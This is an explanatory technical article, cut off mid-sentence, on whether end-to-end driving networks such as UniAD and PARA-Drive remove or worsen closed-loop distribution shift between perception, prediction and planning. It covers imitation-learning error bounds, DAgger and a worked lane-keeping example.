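# Whether end-to-end driving networks remove or worsen closed-loop shift between perception, prediction and planning

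## What do end-to-end driving networks change about the links between modules?

A self-driving car turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers have traditionally divided this work among software modules, each with one task, such as detecting objects, forecasting their motion or planning a path. An interface is what one module passes to the next, such as a list of boxes with positions and speeds. A modular stack consists of separately trained or programmed modules joined by explicit interfaces. Developers instead train an end-to-end network as a whole, from sensor input to driving plan, using errors in the plan to adjust every layer. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the industry's decisive turn toward such networks to 2024 and 2025.

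The links between modules are part of the reason for building end-to-end driving networks. Modules affect each other directly, since a forecaster can work only with the objects that the detector delivers. They also affect each other through the car's motion, since the plan determines where the car goes and therefore what the cameras record next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes end-to-end driving as a response to the brittle interfaces of the modular stack. Researchers disagree on whether it removes the brittleness or moves it somewhere harder to inspect.

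### From camera to brake command

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car, and the driver ahead brakes. In the pipeline Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a localization module first combines satellite, inertial and other readings with a map and passes on the car's own position in its lane. The perception module processes the camera images (and lidar or radar, where the car has them) and passes on a box for the vehicle ahead, with its class, position, size and speed. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames, so later modules receive them as the history of one car.

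The prediction module takes that history and the map and passes on possible futures with their probabilities. It might give an 80 per cent chance that the car ahead stops within four seconds, about 28 metres further on, and a 20 per cent chance that it only slows. The planning module takes these futures and the route and passes on a path with a time at each point. In this example, the planned path has the car slow at just over two metres per second squared and ends five metres behind the other car. The control module converts the path into a brake command.

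Every item on that route has a unit and a meaning. If the car stops too late, an engineer can use the log to find out whether the box, the forecast or the plan was wrong, and Nebot and Berrio Perez count easier debugging and independent replacement of parts among the merits of the layout. Explicit interfaces also let engineers write contracts, which are checkable statements that if the input meets an assumption, the output meets a guarantee. A perception contract might guarantee that if a vehicle stands within 60 metres in plain view, its box lies within half a metre of its true position. The planner's contract can then assume that every box is that accurate and guarantee that the path keeps at least two metres from every vehicle. Engineers can test the two contracts separately and chain them. An explicit interface does not ensure that a contract holds, however. A detector built on a neural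 network will miss some cars in plain view, so its guarantee holds only at some measured rate.

Compact interfaces also lose information. In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues point to the thresholds and filters between modules. If a detector gives a dim shape a 45 per cent chance of being a pedestrian and the threshold is 50 per cent, the planner receives nothing about the shape. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a ball, which can influence the plan only if engineers chose in advance to make balls a detectable object. However, the survey also notes that clearly defined intermediate representations make modular stacks predictable within their established capabilities.

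### Two ways for inputs to depart from the training data

A module that performs well on its own test set can still fail in the car because of interface mismatch, the difference between the inputs it was trained on and those the upstream module delivers on the same scenes. This mismatch can occur even when the car's own motion plays no part. For example, a planner may be trained on hand-labelled boxes, which fit each vehicle closely and move smoothly from frame to frame, but receive detected boxes in the car. If a detected box jumps by half a metre between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the vehicle's apparent speed changes by five metres per second, although its real speed has not changed.

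Forecasting modules are especially exposed to this shift. *PPT* (2024) observes that most researchers train them on accurate annotations, whereas a forecaster in the car has to work from tracks estimated by detection and tracking. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, describes an offboard system that produces its labels after the drive. A tracker links the detected objects through the whole lidar sequence, and a refinement network then processes each object's boxes and points across all frames of its track. A label for one moment can therefore draw on later frames, which are unavailable to a car while driving. The labels are deliberately clean so that forecasters can concentrate on how road users move and interact, without the noise of onboard perception. The paper criticizes earlier datasets for treating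 onboard output as the truth, which built perception errors into the tracks. Training on clean tracks keeps a forecaster from learning those errors as real motion, but leaves it unprepared for noise.

The car's own driving causes the other departure. In the earlier example, the plan ends five metres behind the braking car. If the brakes come on a fifth of a second late with the same force, the car travels three metres further. It is still moving at about 3.6 metres per second where a recorded driver would have stopped, five metres from the bumper ahead. Recordings of competent drivers rarely include close-up views at that speed, so every module now works on scenes for which it has had little training. Self-induced state shift is this gap between the situations in the training data and those the car's own actions bring about.

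Interface mismatch and state shift can each occur alone. A perfect detector would leave no interface mismatch, but a late brake would still bring the car too close. Replaying a recorded drive through the stack produces the mismatch without the state shift, because the stack's outputs don't move the car. On the road, each makes the other worse. The close-up view may degrade the detector's boxes, which may delay the next brake command. Interface-level closed-loop shift here means the combined effect, which is the change in what crosses an interface once the system drives. A short formula can split it into its two parts.

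### Copying recorded drivers, and testing the copy

Self-induced state shift matters largely because planners are usually trained by behaviour cloning, which teaches a policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) to copy recorded expert actions. Human driving logs are plentiful, so the method is easy to scale. Its weakness, according to Guan and colleagues, is that experts generate the training situations while the learner generates its own at test time. A recording also shows only one of several good choices, and once the car has strayed slightly, copying that choice may no longer be possible or desirable.

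A network trained to copy an expert can also match the expert's actions by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the action in the data but does not cause it. A car that is slowing usually keeps slowing, so a network can reproduce much of the recorded braking from the car's own current speed while making little use of the brake lights ahead.

Developers test end-to-end networks in two ways that are easy to confuse. An open-loop test scores the network's plans against recorded driving, and the plans never affect the next input. The usual score resembles average displacement error, which *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) defines for forecasts as the straight-line distance between predicted and recorded positions, averaged over future time steps. Weng and colleagues, for instance, compare six points, one every half second for three seconds, and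 also count how often the planned path overlaps another road user. In the braking example, an open-loop test would score the late brake as a few metres of error, then give the network the next recorded image, taken from where the human driver had been.

In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, in simulation or on the road, and so affects the next input. The stretch of driving the policy produces this way is called a rollout. Here the late brake leads to the close-up view, and the test shows whether the system recovers. Closed-loop simulation has drawbacks, including differences between simulated and real images and the amount of computing it needs, whereas open-loop scores take little computing and are easy to reproduce.

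### Three designs under one name

Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded and use it for any learned system trained to produce a final driving action or plan, whatever its internal structure. This covers at least three layouts, which differ in ways that affect the links between modules.

Some end-to-end networks have no supervised intermediate task. Developers train them on sensor data and the expert's action or path, without requiring them to output bounding boxes or forecasts. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites conditional imitation learning, which maps an image, the car's own measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. The command is necessary because the same view of a junction can require different steering depending on the route. The layers of such a network pass numbers to one another, but none has a named task,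 so there is no identifiable boundary between perception and planning.

Modular end-to-end networks keep named, supervised parts and train them together. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, presents the best-known example, UniAD. It has parts for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy forecasting (which patches of ground other road users will cover) and planning, each with its own labels to match. Because the parts form one differentiable network, training can also work out how a small change in the tracker's weights would alter the final plan, and adjust those weights accordingly. Training a modular stack does not use the planning error to adjust the detector.

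In some end-to-end networks, a camera network computes BEV features, a bird's-eye-view grid of learned features, and both the planner and auxiliary heads read this grid. Auxiliary heads are parts that decode boxes, maps or forecasts, whether or not the planner uses them. In Weng and colleagues' PARA-Drive, the planner takes only the grid and data about the car itself, such as the route command. The mapping, motion and occupancy heads shape the grid during training. On the road, operators can switch these heads off, or run them occasionally for a display or a safety check, without changing the plan. Hu and colleagues would class this layout as multi-task learning and warn of "negative transfer", where training for one task harms another.

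UniAD and PARA-Drive can both display a box around the car ahead, but they differ in how they plan. UniAD's plan depends on the outputs of its tracking and forecasting modules. PARA-Drive produces the box and the plan from the same grid, but its planner does not receive the box, so a correct box does not prove that the plan took the car into account. Guan and colleagues make a related distinction between auxiliary supervision, which may disappear after training, and auxiliary interfaces, which remain visible while the system drives.

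Networks such as UniAD have several interfaces, although people often say they have none. Hu and colleagues describe UniAD's queries, learned vectors that stand for road users and map elements, as "interfaces connecting all nodes". A learned interface like this is a vector of features passed between parts of a network, with no fixed physical meaning. The third number in a box may be a distance in metres and remain so across software updates, whereas the third number in a query has no unit, and retraining may give it another role. PARA-Drive's grid is also a learned interface. UniAD even retains an explicit interface near its end, a predicted occupancy map that it uses to push the finished path away from occupied ground.

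### Absorbed or hidden

Advocates of joint training hold that it lets the network learn to handle the dependence between modules. Guan and colleagues note that in a modular stack, a perception team may improve detection scores that have little to do with planning, since a parked car 80 metres away can count as much as the braking car ahead. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also faults modular stacks for compounding errors and hand-made filters. In joint training, planning errors reach every layer, which should lead the network to learn what the plan needs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, name this joint optimization of features as the advantage over modular pipelines. The later parts also train on the actual outputs of the earlier parts, including their mistakes. *ForeSight* (2025) similarly argues that separate training on curated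 data harms forecasting in real use and that joint training mitigates the harm. Hu and colleagues hold that the form of the interface also helps, because a query can carry more of the scene than a box and so reduce the effect of an upstream error.

Critics reply that joint training hides the coupling, because the parts still depend on one another but an engineer can no longer see how. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) states that end-to-end training should perform better but rules out a clean separation between the parts of a network that extract features and the parts that control the car. Guan and colleagues warn that a unified network can be harder to debug than a modular stack when it fails, and that it may succeed by using a shortcut. The links between parts also lose their contracts because the values they carry no longer have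 units. A test can refute the statement "the box lies within half a metre of the vehicle", but nobody has an equivalent statement for the third number in a query.

The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Hu and colleagues themselves judge planning without intermediate supervision inadequate in safety guarantees and interpretability, and Weng and colleagues present modular end-to-end networks as a way to keep the benefits of both approaches. Supporters of end-to-end training also disagree with each other. Jia, You and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveTransformer* that networks which run perception, prediction and planning in sequence still accumulate errors. Developers can still check a learned network's planned path, because it is in metres and seconds whatever produced it. They can add a trajectory checker, a separate component that accepts, alters or rejects the path before the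 car executes it. But the checker needs an estimate of where the other vehicles are, and if that estimate comes from the same features as the plan, one mistake can make both wrong.

Much of the disagreement depends on which shift people mean. Joint training on recorded drives trains the planner on the network's own imperfect perception of recorded scenes, but it does not by itself add scenes caused by the network's own driving, such as getting too close to the car ahead after braking late.

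## Which shift can joint training remove, and which must remain?

The change in what crosses an interface once the car drives itself has two parts, and they add up exactly. Write f for perception, which turns a sensor reading x into a description of the scene, and g for the planner, which turns the description into a plan. Let z* be the true description, as a careful annotator would label it. D stands for the situations in the recorded drives, and d for the situations the policy reaches when it drives. The loss measures how far a plan departs from what the expert would do in the same situation. A planner trained on true labels starts with the loss of g(z*) on D and ends up, in the car, with the loss of g(f(x)) on d. The rise splits like this:

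```
rise = [loss of g(f(x)) on D − loss of g(z*) on D]
     + [loss of g(f(x)) on d − loss of g(f(x)) on D]
```

The first bracket measures interface mismatch, the change in loss when the planner receives perception's output instead of true labels on the same scenes. The second measures self-induced state shift, the change in loss when the same software runs on different scenes. The identity holds for any networks and any loss because the loss of g(f(x)) on D is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

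Joint training adjusts f and g together to lower the loss of g(f(x)) on D. All its examples come from D and nothing in the training signal depends on the loss on d, so it acts directly only on the first bracket. The second bracket can still grow or shrink as a side effect, because a different network drives the car into different situations. If joint training lowers the loss on D but leaves the loss on d unchanged, the first bracket shrinks, the second grows by the same amount, and the car drives no better than before.

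Perception usually gets worse on unfamiliar scenes, and the split counts this decline in the second bracket, even though a better detector would reduce it. In networks with learned interfaces, the planner has no input for true labels, so the first bracket needs a fixed reference, such as the loss of a separately trained planner that is given those labels. The first bracket can then be negative if the learned features contain useful information that the labels leave out.

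### A car that drifts out of its lane

Suppose a car has one job, which is to stay in the middle of its lane. Its offset y is its distance to the right of the centre, in metres. At each step a side push w, from a crosswind or a sloping road, moves the car, and the planner adds a correction u:

```
new y = y + w + u,   where u = −0.5 × estimated offset
```

The factor of 0.5 comes from imitating an expert who removes half the offset at each step. Perception has a constant bias, so it outputs y + 0.3 instead of y.

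If engineers train the two modules separately, the planner learns from true offsets and treats the biased reading as correct. With no push, the correction is zero only where the reading is zero, so the car settles 0.3 m left of centre. In joint training, the planner receives the biased readings together with the expert's corrections, so it learns to subtract 0.3 m before halving, and the car settles at the centre. If the loss is the error in the correction, the first bracket is 0.15 m for the separately trained stack and zero for the joint network. Retraining only the planner on the biased readings could also remove this error. Sending the planning error back into perception helps further when perception discards information that the planner needs.

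Now suppose the recordings contain only offsets up to 0.5 m either way, and that beyond this range perception's estimate stays at the nearest limit. The joint network's correction can then never exceed 0.25 m a step. Under a steady push of 0.3 m to the right, the car's offset goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 m, then grows by 0.05 m every step. By step 20 the car is 1.375 m off centre. The expert would correct by 0.69 m there, but the network still corrects by 0.25 m. With perfect perception, the same planner would hold the car at 0.6 m, where its correction of half the offset equals the push.

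| Side push per step | Trained apart | Trained jointly | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Holds 0.3 m left | Holds the centre | Holds the centre |
| 0.3 m to the right | Holds 0.3 m right | Drifts right, 0.05 m a step | Holds 0.6 m right |
| 0.3 m to the left | Drifts left, 0.2 m a step | Drifts left, 0.05 m a step | Holds 0.6 m left |

The separately trained stack copes with the push to the right only because its bias acts against that push. Under a push to the left, the bias adds to the push, and the car leaves its lane four times as fast as it would with the joint network. The stack can correct by at most 0.4 m in one direction and 0.1 m in the other, while the joint network can correct by up to 0.25 m in each. Joint training evens out the limits, but their sum is still 0.5 m, which is set by the range of the recordings. Joint training neither causes nor removes the drift,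 and the joint network would get a perfect score in an open-loop test on the recordings.

The shift is only partly self-induced, because the push comes from outside. An expert following the halving rule holds the car at an offset of twice the push, so recordings that stay within 0.5 m contain steady pushes of at most 0.25 m. A new push of 0.3 m would hold the car at 0.6 m, slightly outside the recorded range, even with perfect perception. Any offset beyond 0.6 m results from the network's weak corrections. Without a push, the same network recovers from an offset of 0.8 m, passing through 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15 m, so whether an excursion grows or dies out depends on the road as well as on the network.

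### One mistake in a thousand

The second bracket can become large because a cloned policy's errors compound. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed this and derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem, which applies here to a drive of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε on the situations in the expert's drives, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

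The T²ε bound comes from considering when the policy makes its first mistake. Until then, the policy stays in situations the expert would also have reached, so the chance that the first mistake falls on a given step is at most the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's drives. In the worst case, the policy then incurs the maximum cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The error rates over the whole drive add up to Tε, and multiplying by T gives T²ε.

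If T = 200 (20 seconds at ten decisions a second) and ε = 0.001, the policy makes an average of 0.2 mistakes per recorded drive. When the policy controls the car, the bound on its extra cost is 40, out of a possible 200. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, the same calculation gives about 20, because a mistake can affect only the rest of the drive, which on average is half of it.

The quadratic growth can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which a model learns to predict each item from the correct previous item and makes one mistake per thousand items. At test time the model receives its own previous output instead, and a mistake persists until a second mistake reverses it. Over 200 items, their formula gives about 18 errors, compared with 0.2 when the model always receives the correct previous item. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer,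 Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the equivalent in driving, where a network approaching a yellow light uses its own previous action as a shortcut, so it keeps braking after one mistaken brake. Other researchers had attributed this behavior to confusion about causes. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in those experiments was hidden from the learner, and that the errors come from limited data or a limited policy class and are made worse by feedback.

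The theorem also connects the two brackets. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, the loss on D is ε and the loss on d is at most Tε, so the second bracket is at most (T − 1)ε, or 0.199 in the example. Joint training can therefore limit the second bracket indirectly by reducing ε. Cutting ε to a tenth cuts this bound to a tenth, but the bound still grows with T. The "policy" in the theorem is the whole route from camera to action, so the bound applies to both modular stacks and end-to-end networks, and differs between them only through ε.

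The theorem assumes that the car meets the same conditions as the recorded drivers. The lane-keeping example breaks this assumption. Its joint network makes no errors on the recordings, so the bound on its extra cost would be zero, yet a push slightly stronger than any in the data carries the car out of the lane. The bound is also a worst case, and only closed-loop tests can show how close real planners come to it.

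### Learning from one's own driving

Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, for a policy whose error rate is ε on the situations it reaches itself. Let K be the recoverability constant, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of a drive of T steps is then at most KTε. The proof starts with a drive by the policy alone and hands the last step to the expert, then the last two, and so on back to the start. Handing over each additional step changes the expected cost by at most K times the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at that step.

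With the same numbers, the bound is 0.2 × K, compared with 40 for cloning. The size of the improvement depends on K. A driver can correct a small steering error within a few steps, so K is small. If the policy brakes too late to avoid a collision, even an expert cannot recover, and K may approach T. At K = 200 the bound is also 40, so training on the policy's own driving does not improve the worst-case bound.

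Their algorithm for obtaining such a policy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert drives and the algorithm trains a policy on the recording. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats. At the end, it returns the policy that does best on validation data. The expert can share control at random in early rounds so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant situations, but Ross and colleagues report that giving the policy full control after the first round often works best. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods both at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

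In the lane-keeping example, the first rollout under the 0.3 m push would reach an offset of 0.525 m. The expert would label that offset with a correction of 0.26 m, slightly more than the network had ever produced. Later rounds would gradually extend the data to the 0.6 m offset at which the expert's rule holds the car.

Comparing 40 with 0.2 × K slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because it uses the same ε for both methods. DAgger's guarantee uses the lowest error that any single policy can reach on the pooled data, which can exceed the cloning error because the pool includes awkward situations that the expert never got into. If the pooled error were 0.005, the bound would be K instead of 0.2 × K, plus a constant that does not grow with T. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to K × T and a strongly convex loss, but a deep network's loss is not strongly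 convex in its weights.

DAgger also needs labels from an expert, but Spencer and colleagues point out that human demonstrators often cannot supply them during the drive. They would have to state, moment by moment, how they would steer a car that is not responding to them.

DAgger does not require an end-to-end network. Engineers could apply it to a modular stack by retraining the planner on the detector's output in the situations the stack reaches.

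### When a long drive carries no extra penalty

Behaviour cloning often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, some policy in the learner's class matches the expert exactly, so enough data can push ε towards zero. They found that common imitation-learning benchmarks fall in this regime and that plain cloning solves them well. In the hard regime, no available policy matches the expert, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visits. The learner then cannot avoid the T²ε penalty without further input from the expert.

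They call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot copy the expert perfectly, but no situation is more than C times as common in its own driving as in the expert's. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCKε and T²ε. With C = 10 and K = 5, the example's bound falls from 40 to 10. If C × K exceeds T, the coverage does not lower the bound. They propose a family of methods for this regime, ALICE, which runs the policy in a simulator to find which situations it reaches and corrects the training loss accordingly. Under assumptions that vary by method, ALICE reduces the extra cost to order Tε with no expert data beyond the stored demonstrations.

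They speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications, which is plausible for some driving situations and doubtful for others. The lane-keeping example belongs to the hard regime because its recordings contain nothing more than half a metre off centre. A large fleet's recordings will include plenty of drivers who wandered 0.7 m off centre, but far fewer who closed to within two metres of a braking lorry. C is therefore probably largest in the near-collisions where K is also large.

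Foster and colleagues later proved (2024) that the extra cost does not depend on how long each drive lasts and shrinks as the number of recorded drives grows. This holds if the policy class contains the expert, training maximizes the probability of the recorded actions (that is, minimizes the log loss), and the total cost of a drive has a fixed ceiling. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result.

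This is consistent with the older, quadratic bound. At ε = 0.001 over 200 steps, the chance of making any mistake during a drive is at most 0.2. If a drive is scored only on whether it crashes, the extra crash rate cannot exceed 0.2 either. The quadratic bound has one factor of T because it penalizes every step after the mistake, and another because it adds up a fixed error rate over the steps. Training with the log loss instead controls the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the drive, and that chance falls with more recorded drives, whatever their length.

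In driving, the hardest condition to meet is that the policy class contains the expert. Sriraman and colleagues mention that a human demonstrator may have more sensory input than the robot learning from them. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitation under this kind of mismatch, using learners with partial observations that copied an expert that saw the full state, over tasks of 50 to 450 steps. The shortfall of behaviour cloning grew strongly with task length, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, where the learner could represent the expert, had found little such growth. The 2025 paper suggests that a policy class unable to match the expert may be a more fundamental cause of the growth than a shortage of data.

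Joint training can help here because a learned interface can carry details that bounding boxes leave out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. This moves the system closer to the easy regime. But joint training cannot supply information the sensors miss, such as the sound of a siren in a car without microphones.

Experts also make slips. Sriraman and colleagues model a demonstrator who follows an ideal policy but at each step, with probability η, draws an action from a noise distribution instead. The number of recorded drives a learner needs to match the ideal policy then grows roughly as 1/(1 − η) raised to the power T, the number of steps. Over 200 steps, a slip rate of 1 per cent raises it seven- or eightfold, and a rate of 5 per cent raises it about 30,000-fold. If the learner can query the same imperfect expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows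 only polynomially with T. The model treats slips as independent, whereas a human driver's lapse of attention lasts for many steps in a row. The paper's experiments use arithmetic and mathematics problems, so the figures are only a warning for driving.

### Steering is a continuous quantity

Every bound so far that uses ε counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This makes sense for a choice between "brake" and "accelerate", but not for steering, where 2.01 degrees is practically as good as 2.00. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the difficulty is fundamental. With n noiseless examples of a smooth function, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still never match the function exactly. Then ε = 1, and the quadratic bound for a 200-step drive is 40,000, although the cost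 cannot exceed 200. The 2024 result also fails here because its measure of agreement is equally strict.

Plain cloning can still fail when we measure the size of the error instead. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially fast both under the expert's control and with no control. Even so, if the learned policy is also smooth, chooses one action at a time and adds at most a fixed amount of noise, its error in execution can grow relative to its training error by a factor of 1.05 per step. That is a factor of about 17,000 over 200 steps, although the growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

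The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. Each expert stabilizes its own world but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which world is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not match the demonstrations. Any policy that matches them well makes one of the worlds unstable, and small errors then grow. If the dynamics may be unstable to begin with, no method that learns from expert data alone can avoid exponential error growth.

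Plain cloning avoids the closed-loop problem if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, or if the learned policy itself keeps the car stable. In the second case, the error in execution is at most a constant times the training error, however long the drive. In the lane-keeping example, the halving rule halves any disturbance at each step, and the formula for this bound gives a constant of 5. For the joint network, this holds only within the recorded half metre. Beyond it, the correction no longer grows with the offset, so disturbances stop shrinking and the bound no longer applies.

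Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices prevent errors from growing exponentially, without repeated queries to an expert. The first is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before it takes in a new observation. This breaks the rapid feedback from each error to the next, provided that the system settles when left alone. A car under direct steering does not settle, because an uncorrected offset persists. The condition is easier to meet if the planner outputs a path and a low-level controller follows it, an argument Zhang and colleagues make for robots that receive position commands. PARA-Drive's plan of six points over three seconds has the form of a chunk, but a car cannot safely execute all of it without new observations,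 because a pedestrian may step out in the meantime.

The second practice is to add small random errors to the expert's actions during recording, so the data show how the expert recovers. In the lane-keeping example, random nudges that carried the car past half a metre would extend the range in which perception and the planner give the right correction. On a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues found that injecting enough noise worked about as well as more advanced iterative methods. Their theory requires an expert who can recover from disturbances. Competent drivers can recover from moderate nudges, but engineers would not use the method to create near-collisions on a public road.

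Driving is easier than the constructed worst cases in one respect. Those cases depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics, but developers know fairly precisely how their own vehicle responds to steering and brakes, so they can check a lane-keeping policy for stability before it drives. The dynamics also include how another driver responds when the car merges in front of them, and for that developers rely much more on recordings of what other people did.

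## Does joint training absorb the errors modules pass to one another?

In the lane-keeping example, joint training cancelled a constant 0.3 m bias because the planner learned from the same readings it would later receive. Real detectors err less predictably, and may miss a car in one frame and find it in the next. Hu and colleagues built UniAD to train perception, prediction and planning modules together on such errors. Other researchers have since removed and restored connections between its modules to find out which ones help.

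### From the camera images to UniAD's plan

UniAD first turns the camera images into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid of features. The grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre across, and reaches 51.2 m from the car in each direction. Each cell holds 256 numbers. Later parts of the network read the grid by attention. They compare a query with many cells, give each cell a weight and add the weighted contents to the query.

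The tracking part starts with 900 queries. Detection queries pick up road users that have just come into view, and track queries follow the ones found in earlier frames. The mapping part uses another 300 queries for lanes, dividers and crossings, plus one for the drivable area. For each road user, the motion part then produces six possible paths over six seconds, using the other road users, the map and the grid features near each path's endpoint.

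One query in the tracking set, the ego query, represents the self-driving car. The motion part processes it with the other queries, adding information about the surrounding traffic and producing a rough plan. The occupancy part predicts which cells other road users will cover over the next two seconds. The planner then combines the ego query with a learned code for the route command (left, right or forward), reads the BEV grid again and outputs six points covering three seconds.

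A box describes a car with about ten numbers, while a query uses 256, which the network computes from a wide area of the grid. Hu and colleagues therefore expect queries to reduce the effect of upstream errors.

Queries also carry training signals better than thresholded detections do. When a dim shape falls just below the detector's threshold, a slight change to the detector's weights still leaves the planner with nothing, so the planning error doesn't indicate which way to change them. The numbers in a query vary continuously, so the same slight change alters the plan a little, and training can use that effect to adjust the weights.

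### Where a planning error goes

Hu and colleagues train UniAD in two stages because they found this more stable. They first train tracking and mapping for six epochs (passes through the training data), then train all the parts together for 20 epochs on the sum of their losses. The planning loss penalizes distance from the recorded path and overlap with other road users. It also penalizes near misses by enlarging the car's own bounding box by up to a metre.

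Suppose the network plans to brake too late behind the car ahead. Training first adjusts the planner, then propagates the error back through the ego query to the motion module, and from there to the track and map queries. This can change what the tracker records about the car ahead, even if the decoded box stays the same.

However, planning errors don't train UniAD's first layers, which turn images into BEV features. To save memory, Hu and colleagues freeze the image network in both training stages, and in the second stage they also freeze the encoder that builds the BEV grid. Planning errors don't train the occupancy part's own layers either, because its map affects the plan only through a correction made at run time. As published, UniAD therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of an end-to-end network, in which planning errors correct every layer. Its training falls between full joint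 training and the less demanding remedy from the lane-keeping example, retraining the planner on perception's actual output.

Training the forecaster on real detections exposed it to their errors, but Hu and colleagues also had to change the labels so that it could learn physically possible paths. If the tracker places a car one metre to the left of its true position, a forecast that starts there and aims for the car's true position half a second later has to move a metre sideways. Starting with no sideways speed, that takes an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of a tyre's grip on a dry road. Hu and colleagues therefore smooth the target paths during training, using an optimizer that limits acceleration, curvature and jerk while keeping each path close to the true one, especially at its end. This reduced the average error of the best of the six forecasts from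 0.747 to 0.710 m.

Some interface mismatch remains inside UniAD's tracker. During training, UniAD carries a track query into the next frame only if its box overlaps a labelled box enough. There are no labels on the road, so UniAD uses the query's confidence score instead, with thresholds of 0.4 for new objects and 0.35 for tracked ones. A confident false detection that training would have discarded can therefore persist at run time. The training sequences are also only five frames long, whereas a query can survive much longer on a real drive.

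### UniAD's own ablation

Hu and colleagues tested the design by training versions of it with parts left out. They used nuScenes, a dataset of short clips of real driving, and scored the plans in an open-loop test. They trained these versions for eight epochs instead of 20.

| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads on shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planning alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
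| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Full network | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The full network did best on both measures. Separate heads did slightly worse than planning alone, which fits Hu and colleagues' warning about negative transfer. But every row in the table is a learned network that plans from its own features, so the table only compares joint designs with one another. It leaves out the stack that joint training is supposed to improve on, in which a planner is trained on true labels and then run on detections.

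The last step in the table also mixes two changes. Adding the occupancy part reduced the average error by only a centimetre but cut collisions by 40 per cent. Only a network with that part can use the run-time correction, so some of the drop in collisions may come from the correction and not from joint training. In a separate test of the planner, the correction lowered the collision rate, averaged over the three time horizons, from 0.73 to 0.53 per cent, but raised the average error from 1.07 to 1.15 m.

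The forecasting results are more encouraging for joint training. The full network had a forecasting error of 0.728 m, compared with 0.858 m for the version with separate heads, although their tracking scores were almost the same (0.358 and 0.356, where 1 is perfect). The later parts apparently made better use of perception that was no more accurate, as they should if they had learned to cope with its errors.

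Hu and colleagues also trained UniAD in three sizes. The tracking score rose from 0.241 in the smallest to 0.409 in the largest, but the planning error only fell from 1.04 to 1.03 m and collisions from 0.32 to 0.29 per cent. Perhaps the planner works very well even when tracking is poor, or perhaps the test hardly requires tracking. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because Weng and colleagues report that AD-MLP, a planner that uses no cameras, only the car's own state and past path, has a lower average error on nuScenes than UniAD.

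### When the tracker misses a car

According to Hu and colleagues, UniAD's plan can stay reasonable even when the tracker misses an object or gets its heading badly wrong. In their example of two consecutive frames at a junction, the tracker misses a fast-approaching car in the first frame but finds it in the second, and misses a stationary car in both. The planner still attends strongly to both cars' locations.

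The planner could plausibly compensate for a missed car because it reads the BEV grid directly, so the car can influence the plan without a track query. In a stack that passes only boxes, a car without a box cannot influence the plan. Attention shows where the planner gathered information, but the path might have been the same without that information. Erasing the missed car from the images and checking whether the plan changes would be a stronger test.

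The second route fails when the grid is wrong. In one failure case that Hu and colleagues publish, a large trailer with a white container fills the road and the tracker gets its size wrong. They say UniAD fails mainly in rare scenes that affect all modules at once.

### Cutting the links

PARA-Drive began as a study of the connections between UniAD's modules. Weng and colleagues fixed a bug in UniAD's code, retrained the network and changed the scoring. The old method ignored the car's heading and used half-metre grid cells, so even the paths human drivers had actually taken had a collision rate of 0.38 per cent. With an oriented box and a finer grid, that rate fell to zero. UniAD's ablation used the old method, which leaves out frames with these false human collisions when scoring a planner but is still a coarse way to distinguish collision rates of 0.717 and 0.430 per cent.

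Under the new scoring, which also counts collisions with pedestrians, UniAD had an average error of 0.83 m and a collision rate of 0.40 per cent. Weng and colleagues then cut two links:

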